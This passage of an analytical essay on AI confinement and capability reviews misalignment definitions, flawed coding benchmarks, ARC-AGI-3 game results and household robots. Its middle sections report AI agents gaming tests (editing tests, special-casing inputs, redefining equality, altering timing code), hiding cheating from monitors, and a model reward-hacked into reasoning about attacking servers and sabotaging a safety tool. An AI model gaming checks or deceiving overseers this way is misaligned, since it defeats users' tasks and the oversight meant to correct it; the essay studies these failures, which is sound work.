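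They object to how people usually define misalignment. As they read the definition, a system's objective is misaligned if pursuing it well can end in catastrophe. Suppose the taxis work as intended, professional drivers lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. The taxis' objective would then be misaligned, but so would that of any machine that replaces workers. Since almost any technology can have terrible indirect effects, the definition is no use for deciding which systems are safe to use.

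They therefore distinguish strategic from agnostic misalignment. In the strategic kind, a system changes the world as part of raising its score, as the taxis do when they get rid of their passengers. In the agnostic kind, it only learns how the world is, and the harm comes later. A system that uses viewing records to learn which films people like is agnostic, even if its recommendations lead people to watch television all night.

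The formal version uses a "buffered environment", a simplified simulation of the real world. A learner is non-strategic if it trains in such an environment and its behaviour there is acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that learning from a fixed set of examples is non-strategic, because a prediction about one example does not affect which example comes next. This result covered most machine learning in use in 2020, including image recognition and translation. Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, often on programming tasks, so the proof covers less of current practice.

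For systems that learn by trial and error in a simulator, they propose that a person inspect a random sample of runs. If the person can always recognise an unacceptable run, the number to inspect is

m ≥ ln(1/ν) / δ

where ν is the acceptable risk of being misled by a lucky sample. With δ at 1% and ν at 5%, m is 300. If more than 1% of runs were unacceptable, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be below 5%. For a limit of one run in a million, the person would have to watch about three million.

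This check would have caught box surfing, because anyone watching the game can see it. It would also have caught Ofria's part-time organisms if he had tested each one repeatedly, since an organism detected in half its tests would pass ten in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. But no number of runs would have exposed the organisms that recognised the test inputs, because the theorem applies only to the environment the sample comes from. Looking at the evolved circuit's output would not have revealed that the circuit was a radio, either.

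Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that people may fail to recognise a bad run. They imagine a chatbot trained to make people happy that does so by gradually making them less intelligent, which a person reading the conversations might never notice. They expect the inspection method to work only in narrow applications, and they consider reinforcement learning in the real world always unsafe. They thus defend a limited form of confinement, in which a system learns a narrow task in a simulator and someone who knows what to look for inspects it.

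It does less to defend the safety claim. If the warehouse simulator contains no fire door, a planner that blocks the real one can still count as non-strategic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would class the harm as an indirect effect of technology rather than an alignment problem. That may be a sensible way to divide up research, but it doesn't stop the planner from blocking the exit.

### What games can show about extinction

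Some people cite experiments like hide-and-seek as evidence that a powerful AI could destroy humanity. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would need to contain to support or undermine such a conclusion. They consider the hypothesis that almost any stated goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true.

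They compare the problem to a dispute over whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle the dispute, however accurate it is otherwise. In the same way, a model that is to test an argument for extinction must contain whatever the argument relies on. Kovarik and colleagues arrive at these conditions:

- The designers of the model have at least tried to make it reasonably accurate.
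- The things people care about, such as happiness or harm, are not basic elements of the model. An agent with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" shows nothing about how hard it is to specify harm.
- An agent can alter or dismantle almost anything in the environment.
- Some outcome represents human extinction.
- There is at least one way around restrictions. The environment may contain other agents that respond flexibly, let the system copy itself, house the restrictions where the system can tamper with them, or behave in ways its designers do not know about.

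For a rigorous proof, experts must also be able to work out nearly optimal strategies in the model. A perfect simulation of the real world would meet every condition except this one, but a model simple enough to solve will probably fail one of the others.

Hide-and-seek fails several of the conditions. Whether a seeker can see a hider is a basic fact that the simulator computes, the walls are fixed, and no outcome represents extinction. It partly meets the last condition, because the designers did not know about box surfing. Kovarik and colleagues say much the same of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a program learned to circle collecting points instead of finishing the race. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model seems to fail too, because the things people value are its basic variables.

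So these experiments and theorems cannot show whether AI will cause extinction. They can still be evidence about one step of the argument, and Kovarik and colleagues allow that the question can be divided into parts and studied with simpler models. The step that matters for the safety claim is much more modest, because a robot can be unsafe without threatening humanity, for example by blocking a fire door.

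The designers of a prepared domain could also treat these conditions as a list of things to leave out. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate ways around restrictions with a robot that must stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper, or rub out the chalk. A warehouse owner can bolt down the racks, keep the robot off the internet, and put the emergency stop where the robot cannot reach it. People are harder to leave out, because someone has to load the shelves and repair the robot.

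## Programming tasks scored by automatic tests

Programming looks like one of the easiest kinds of skilled work to turn into a prepared domain. Somebody describes the change they want, a computer carries out each instruction exactly, and automatic tests check whether the change works. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. People can therefore score thousands of attempts without reading them, and AI companies use these scores to measure and train language models.

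The models do this work as agents. When an agent receives a request, the model issues commands and the software around it, called a harness, carries them out. This lets the agent read and edit files, run programs and try again when something fails. Since an agent can type almost anything a human programmer can, the safety claim depends heavily on the tests.

### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task is based on a bug that someone reported in an open-source program and human programmers later fixed. The agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its revised code passes hidden tests, some of which check that nothing else has broken.

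To build this set, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older collection, three engineers to a task, and remove the unfair ones. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it re-examined. OpenAI chose those tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the percentage does not apply to the whole set. But these faulty tasks alone, about 82 of them, make up 16% of the set's 500 tasks. An agent that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

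In 35.5% of the re-examined tasks, the tests required details that the request did not mention. One task is to improve a tool that draws diagrams of programs. Its tests check for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the request, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those requested. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three, because the original programmers had fixed all three at once.

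Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the request did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included roughly which version of the program had introduced it. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce repairs or the wording of tasks from memory. The scores therefore partly measured what the models had been trained on. OpenAI stopped reporting them. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

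OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by humans counted 200 broken tasks, and software engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249. Many of the faults were the same as before, but some tests were so lenient that they passed incomplete work. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

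If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lenient tests probably explain some of those passes, and memory or lucky guesses may explain others. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has seen a similar gap between test results and code quality in ordinary work. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an agent whose code for real open-source projects often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review.

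The programmers who wrote these tests wanted to check one particular change, often one they had discussed at length, and had no reason to define every acceptable solution. Better tests are possible, but producing them takes a lot of work, as two rounds of expert review of SWE-bench Verified show.

### Tests that contradict the request

An agent can exploit a test that accepts bad work. In June 2025 METR reported that models in its evaluations were doing this. It had used automated methods to search their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting. METR concluded that the models were aware that users did not want this behaviour and cheated anyway. In one case, o3 altered the timing function that the scoring software used to measure its program's speed.

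o3's behaviour resembles that of the evolved program that deleted the files of correct answers, but that program had no information about what the researchers wanted. If METR is right, o3 had such information and acted against it, so its behaviour was misaligned in Carlsmith's sense rather than a failure of competence.

It is hard to measure how often agents cheat on normal tasks, because cheats and honest solutions can both pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and short puzzles from LiveCodeBench, another benchmark, and had a language model change the tests. In one version of each task, a single expected answer is wrong. For example, a function that counts certain integers should return 2, but the test accepts only 3. In the other version,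 two tests contradict each other. The researchers told the agents to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests included one wrong answer. The table gives results for the tasks with contradictory tests, first under the usual rules and then when an agent could end the task by asking for a human.

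| Model | Passed, usual rules | Passed, with the option to ask for a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | Much smaller reduction |

More capable models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5 was also an exception on the short puzzles with one wrong answer, where it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Agents cheated more on tasks that were easy in their original form, possibly because cheating also requires some understanding of the code.

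The agents cheated in four main ways. Some edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls and changed its answer on the second. The fourth way was to redefine "equal". GPT-5, for example, once made a value count as equal to any piece of text. The last three methods literally obey the instruction not to edit the tests but still defeat the purpose of the request. Claude models mostly edited the tests, whereas GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods.

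Zhong and colleagues also tried ordinary engineering remedies. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored that performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. The wording of the instructions had a very large effect on the short puzzles. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop if a test was wrong. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest instruction. On SWE-bench, a strict instruction reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

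When the researchers had another language model read transcripts of successful cheating, it recognised 86–89% of the cases on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the realistic SWE-bench tasks. In one case it missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had justified the wrong behaviour as compatibility with older versions. The researchers could not tell whether this was a deliberate excuse or a misunderstanding. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' inspection method needs someone who can always recognise a bad run, and that condition is not met here, even though every step is recorded.

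These percentages are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in everyday work, because an agent can usually pass an ordinary task honestly. They are more relevant to training, because OpenAI's audits found real tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, the fault that ImpossibleBench imitates. If a company trains a model on such tasks, correct work gets no reward and the training reinforces whatever else passes the tests.

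### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

By mid-2026, cheating was frequent enough to spoil a measurement of capability, METR's estimate of a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

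METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same type of harness. It counts as cheating any attempt that exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

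| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so this can underestimate its ability. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model.

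METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other leading models mainly on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the published text, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

This is a problem for the confinement claim. People need to know how capable a system is to choose adequate precautions, and specification gaming has left the testers uncertain about Sol's capability by a factor of more than twenty. METR is somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because monitoring that catches this should also catch worse tendencies. It adds that a future model with fewer visible problems might have improved or might only have learned to avoid detection.

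### Repairing the training tasks

Specification gaming is called reward hacking when the measure is a training reward, and developers respond to it largely by repairing their tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of agents, lists 305 fixes across 114 collections of code for training environments during a single training run. Some environments leaked answers. One returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the official repair in the project's recorded history. Other tasks were broken because the request was blank or a necessary program was missing. The developers had audited the environments before training, but found many problems only once agents were competing for reward.

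Xiaomi had similar trouble with its model MiMo-V2.6. Agents that were supposed to repair a program instead downloaded a version that already contained the repair (*MiMo-V2.6*, 2026). This could be sensible in an ordinary job, but it counts as reward hacking here because Xiaomi wanted the agents to practise working out repairs from a report, and the tests scored a downloaded repair the same as one the agent had worked out.

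Xiaomi assigned another agent to look for weaknesses in the environments, fixed the ones it found, and repeated the process until the agent found no more. If the safety claim is right, this kind of engineering should be enough, and it evidently removes many faults. But its success depends on how good the searching agent is. KataGo's developer also trained it against the known ring attacks, and newly trained adversaries found others. A more capable model may likewise find weaknesses that Xiaomi's agent missed.

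Both the environment's tests and its outer boundary can fail. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents it was testing acted on systems outside a test environment that was meant to be isolated. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own systems that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It reports improvement since then, which it tentatively credits to changes in its training environments. It also says reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

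### What else a model learns from cheating

So far the damage has been a wrong score or bad code. But in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that a model which learns to cheat on programming tasks can also start to misbehave elsewhere. Their paper is called *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Researchers use "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on something narrow makes a model misbehave broadly. "RL" is reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

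The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected. They had not trained it to deceive anyone, but in later tests it reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be safer than it was. When asked about its goals, it reasoned privately about attacking Anthropic's servers and then gave a reassuring answer about wanting to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

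After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until a particular context brings it out.

The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that hacking its rewards was acceptable. The model still hacked, but its wider misbehaviour fell sharply. Anthropic calls this instruction an inoculation prompt. Telling the model not to hack made the wider misbehaviour worse, since it learned to hack anyway. Anthropic's explanation is that a model that cheats against a prohibition learns something like "I do what I am not supposed to do", which applies everywhere, while a model that cheats with permission learns only a way of completing these tasks. The company says it uses the technique to train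 Claude.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the central result with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 puzzles with incorrect tests, based on ImpossibleBench, and told the model about ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then tested them in situations that had nothing to do with the puzzles. In one, the model could use blackmail to prevent the installation of a monitoring system. In another, a model working at a trading firm could invent an offence by a human colleague in order to gain influence. The table gives an overall misalignment score that averages ten measures:

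| Training | Learned to cheat | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Faulty tests, with an instruction that cheating is acceptable | Yes | About the same as in models that never cheated |
| Faulty tests, after reading documents that present cheating as acceptable | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Repaired tests | No | No comparable rise |

The last row shows that reinforcement learning on puzzles was not enough to cause the problem. The result in the third row was surprising. Jose and Stastny had trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then defended this view in questioning and debate, but it became more misaligned than the models not trained on the documents. A developer who relied on what the model said about cheating would have expected it to be less misaligned.

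Another replication, from the UK AI Security Institute, was less clear. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts. However, the models rarely misbehaved in any test except the one about framing a colleague, and the error bars were fairly wide. In a discussion of the findings, one of the researchers agreed that the results make it hard to say much about the prompts. The spread of misbehaviour therefore seems real but depends on the model and the training, and the evidence for inoculation is encouraging but not settled.

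All three groups worked with models that had a strong push towards cheating, and the first two supplied hints. The experiments show what can follow once a model has learned to hack its rewards, but not how often a company's normal training teaches a model to do so.

### Deep deceptiveness

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had already argued, in his 2023 essay *Deep Deceptiveness*, that training a system not to deceive people may fail for a more basic reason. If misleading its operators would help a system reach its goals, and the system is good at finding and using helpful facts, it will tend to discover this. It can do so by combining ways of thinking that are harmless and useful on their own. Developers can train it to avoid thoughts that look like deception, but they cannot train it to stop combining useful ideas without making it much less intelligent.

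Soares illustrates this with an AI that plans laboratory experiments. Long lists of instructions cause delays because people stop to review them. Training has made the AI avoid any thought about getting around the reviewers, so it sees only an unexplained delay. It restates the delay as an abstract problem like those it has met in strategy games, then solves that problem. The solution reduces the chance of careful review, although the training process detected no deception in any of the steps. Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real systems to reason in stranger ways.

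He sees two possible remedies. Developers can build a system for which deceiving people would not actually be useful, or they can make sure the system never puts the relevant ideas together. He thinks the second requires developers to understand a system's reasoning far better than they seem to expect.

In programming, the corresponding fact is that the tests can be passed without a correct program. ImpossibleBench fits his argument quite well. Telling models not to touch the tests blocks one way of doing this, but GPT-5 and o3 often found another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is a more direct check. The research group built programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable scoring, trained models on some kinds and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models then cheated more on the unfamiliar kinds whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

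There is also evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to the scoring process itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader (whatever assigns the reward) favours some harmless feature f of a program, such as a compact way of writing loops, and the company's leaders dislike it. In the other set, the grader dislikes f and the leaders favour it. The researchers then measured

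grader gap = rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second copy

The gap is 100 points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the leaders, and zero for one that ignores both. In versions of o3 saved during a training run without safety training, the gap tended to grow as training went on, while similar gaps between parties other than the grader stayed near zero. A GPT-OSS model had a gap of 33 points before other researchers trained it to hack rewards and 86 points afterward.

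The same method worked for honesty. A late version of o3 was much more likely than an early one to keep or break a promise depending on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking, since a model that follows the grader can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. This resembles Soares's first remedy, because dishonesty is not useful in such a case. But the model may stop being honest if it later concludes that nobody is grading.

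Other results fit Soares's argument less well. A stricter instruction cut GPT-5's cheating on the puzzles from 92% to 1%, with the same faulty tests in place. The wording would have made little difference to a system that exploited every helpful fact. A defender of Soares could answer that the new wording changed what GPT-5 was trying to achieve. Even so, the existence of an exploit was not enough by itself to make GPT-5 cheat.

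The Anthropic study also supports him less than it first appears to. Helping an imaginary criminal earns no points on a programming test, so the model does not seem to have misbehaved more widely because it saw an advantage in doing so. The effect of inoculation prompts also suggests this, since they change what the cheating means but not the tests, the tricks or the rewards. It seems more likely that the model learned what sort of character it was meant to be. That is also dangerous, but it has a different remedy, because developers can influence what the model learns about its character without removing every exploit.

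Training on good behaviour has had some success too. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on a test of whether models blackmail people, which Claude Opus 4 did up to 96% of the time. It warns that training on situations close to the test can suppress bad behaviour there but not elsewhere. Soares expects training to look successful while systems are immature and to fail when they can reason more abstractly, so good results from present models are only weak evidence against his view. A better test would be to train a series of increasingly capable models to avoid one set of exploits, and then see whether the stronger ones more often use exploits that were not in their training.

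## Games without instructions and unfamiliar homes

The programming agents in the previous section worked from a written request, and automatic tests scored the result. If the capability claim is right, AI should do badly when people supply neither. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, released a collection of video games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains their design.

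The foundation's view at the time was close to the capability claim. It held that reasoning models could automate work in any domain that their training covers well and where answers can be checked exactly, such as programming with automatic tests. It argued that people can also reason in domains where they lack such knowledge, and it built the games to measure this gap between people and models.

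### What a player sees

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell, or undoes the last move, and most games allow only some of these. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are, or what counts as winning. The prompt tells AI models only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how their replies work. People get about as little help. In a separate study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a tutorial explains the controls, but the instructions say that each game's goal is unknown and that players must discover it by experimenting.

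The designers tried to remove anything a player could know from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green never means "go". Players need only ideas that the designers consider basic to human thought, such as that objects persist and collide, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers also tested whether a new game was too similar to an older one. It probably was if one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions.

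The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. It uses half of the hidden ones to test commercial models and half for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because a program that tries everything will eventually stumble on a solution. For a level that the AI completes, it is roughly

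S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level it does not complete scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level makes up 1/15 of the score and the last makes up 5/15.

The designers capped the credit for a single level slightly above 100% in case an AI found an exploit, such as a way to finish a level in two actions when people need 20. Without the cap, one exploit could dominate the average for the whole game.

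Very low scores are easy to misread, because a model can complete some levels and still score close to zero. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person on a level. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, using three to four times as many actions as a person, would score about 0.5%.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with ten people to a game. It considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first encounter with it. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means some people solved each one, though an ordinary person would probably not finish them all. The baseline h is the median among the people who completed a level. Because it excludes everyone who got stuck, it is harder to beat than the average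 tester's performance.

### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

At release, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% in the figures the foundation revised in April. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). It also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% under similarly minimal conditions.

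OpenAI has since released a newer model, and a high score on puzzles may not make a model more useful. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than what came before but worse in many practical ways, and kept using a Claude model for most work.

The models may have done so badly in March because the grids themselves caused trouble. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five of the public games rewritten as short strings of text. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than the models, which suggests that some of the gap came from seeing and spatial reasoning rather than from discovering rules. The evidence is limited, because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature and the text versions could only approximate them. ARC Prize believes that perception was not the obstacle, since a model with suitable software around it had solved a game through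 the same grid format.

The reasons for the rise are harder to establish, because the companies have not published how they trained these models. The Decoder notes that Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's gain, and it considers targeted training a plausible factor. ARC Prize had worried in advance that a developer could generate millions of puzzles in the style of a benchmark, have a model solve them, and train it on the solutions that pass a check. It believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours (3 is green, 6 is magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

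If OpenAI or Anthropic did train its model on thousands of imitation games, that would weaken the claim that the models can handle anything new, but it would not be quite enough to defend the capability claim. Such training isn't enveloping, because it changes the machine rather than the place where it works, and the hidden games stay as unfamiliar to the machine as their designers could make them. People who have played many video games also learn new ones faster.

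Astra's written notes show roughly how it played. During a game it recorded where objects were, which rules it had inferred, and what it planned to do, in a compressed notation it made up as it went along. One note listed the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Another mapped operations such as "rotate" to the cells that triggered them. In another test, researchers let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize saw no sign that it tried to break out of the isolated environment where this code ran.

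The notes are fairly direct evidence for the first three steps of the argument against confinement. Astra found regularities in a game that nobody had described to it, used them to predict the results of its actions, and planned with those predictions. Unlike the board inside Othello-GPT, much of Astra's model of the game could be read directly in its notes, though Astra may have done other reasoning that it did not write down.

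### Astra's other score

On the day it published the 62.7% score, ARC Prize also published a 99.9% score for the same model on the same hidden games, and the difference came from the harness.

Under the Standard harness, a model can keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's provider designed. For Astra, the adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, while the Standard harness discards it. Users of the adapter cannot read this reasoning. The adapter also condenses long conversations to make room for more.

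Astra can also spend more or less effort on reasoning before it acts. ARC Prize ran it at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. At the maximum setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could complete the games. Instead, once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

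OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that the low scores of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had puzzled it. In one six-level game it described, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past level one. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, Sol completed all six levels.

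The dispute in September was partly about an unfair comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% without it. The fair comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. But it acknowledges that the adapter uses documented features available to any developer, so a customer can assemble the same system.

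ARC Prize changed its position too. In March it had said that official scores would not involve a harness, because a future general intelligence should not need outside help with a new task. It now reports both results and labels them separately, on the grounds that they measure different things. In a statement OpenAI published at the launch, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, says that Astra effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

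### Whether a harness prepares the domain

A defender of the capability claim might say the 99.9% result proves it, since Astra did best when engineers had arranged things for it. Whether this argument is right depends on what the harness contains.

Some harnesses do prepare the domain. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recordings of people. Researchers at Duke University built a less extreme one around three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The harness helped only where the game suited its strategies, as we would expect if the capability claim is true.

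The Provider Adapter does not prepare the domain, because nothing in it describes a game. It gives a model access to its earlier reasoning, which would help with any long task, such as repairing a program or planning a journey. A person who forgot her thoughts after every move and had only her own notes would also do worse at these games.

Extra memory is also not enough without a capable model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May 2026 result for OpenClaw, an agent program that its testers adapted for these games and allowed to store memories and run code. It scored 5.2% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

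The 99.9% score is therefore better for judging the capability claim, because the claim is about what AI systems can do, and people use models inside harnesses. The 62.7% score is better for comparing different companies' models, since every model gets the same simple interface. It is also more informative about whether a model can decide for itself what is worth remembering, which ARC Prize would like to know.

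The gap between the scores also matters for the confinement claim. A regulator who tested Astra at its lowest setting with the Standard harness would have seen it earn about a third of the available score. At the same setting, the model earned nearly the full score once the software stopped discarding its reasoning. A safety case based on the weaker system would not cover the stronger one, which is consistent with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's warning that a memory can turn a model into a different kind of agent.

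People still cost less. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus a small bonus for each game they completed.

### How closed the games still are

According to ARC Prize, the main limits of its test are that the games are deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same result), each has a fixed goal, and each fits on one small grid. Programmers wrote every rule, as they did for the chess and Go that AlphaZero learned, but here the player isn't given the rules.

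AlphaZero was given the rules of its games and practised at length, whereas Astra solved the hidden games on first contact without being given the rules, and in fewer actions than most of the people who solved them. So the claim that AI needs a description of its surroundings in advance has failed, at least for surroundings this small. The results don't contradict Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, because the rules that a player discovers on the first level still hold on the last. The games also give a clear signal when a level is complete, while a person who rearranges an office or comforts a friend may never get one.

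Mistakes in the games also have minor consequences. A player can restart a level at any time, and some games let the player undo a move. Pressing a key to find out what it does is a good strategy for an agent on a grid, but trial and error would be a poor way to find out what a valve does in a chemical plant.

### Robots in homes they have not seen

Homes lack most of these conveniences. Furniture, lighting and clutter differ from one home to the next, plates break, and nobody has written down the rules. Floridi therefore expected household robots to look more like washing machines than butlers.

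Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, has tested the prediction fairly directly. In April 2025 it reported results for π0.5, a neural network that takes in camera images and a spoken or typed request and controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The researchers took the robot to homes not in the network's training data and asked it to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. The robot placed dishes in a sink, put things away in drawers, and picked up clothes from the floor. Some of these jobs took ten minutes or more, and the network chose the intermediate steps itself.

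Only a small part of the training data, about 400 hours from roughly 100 homes, came from robots like this one doing housework. The rest included data from other robots and captioned pictures from the internet. The robot performed better in new homes when its training data covered more homes. With about 100 homes, it did nearly as well in an unfamiliar home as a version that had trained in that home. This suggests that varied experience can replace training in the specific place where a robot will work.

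The results come from the company's own tests, and the robot was far from able to do a butler's job. Researchers scored it on the share of steps it completed, so moving half the dishes into the sink earned about half the marks. It sometimes failed to open an unfamiliar drawer or repeated a step it had already done. In November 2025 the company reported that a later model, which also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections, failed about half as often on some of the hardest tasks.

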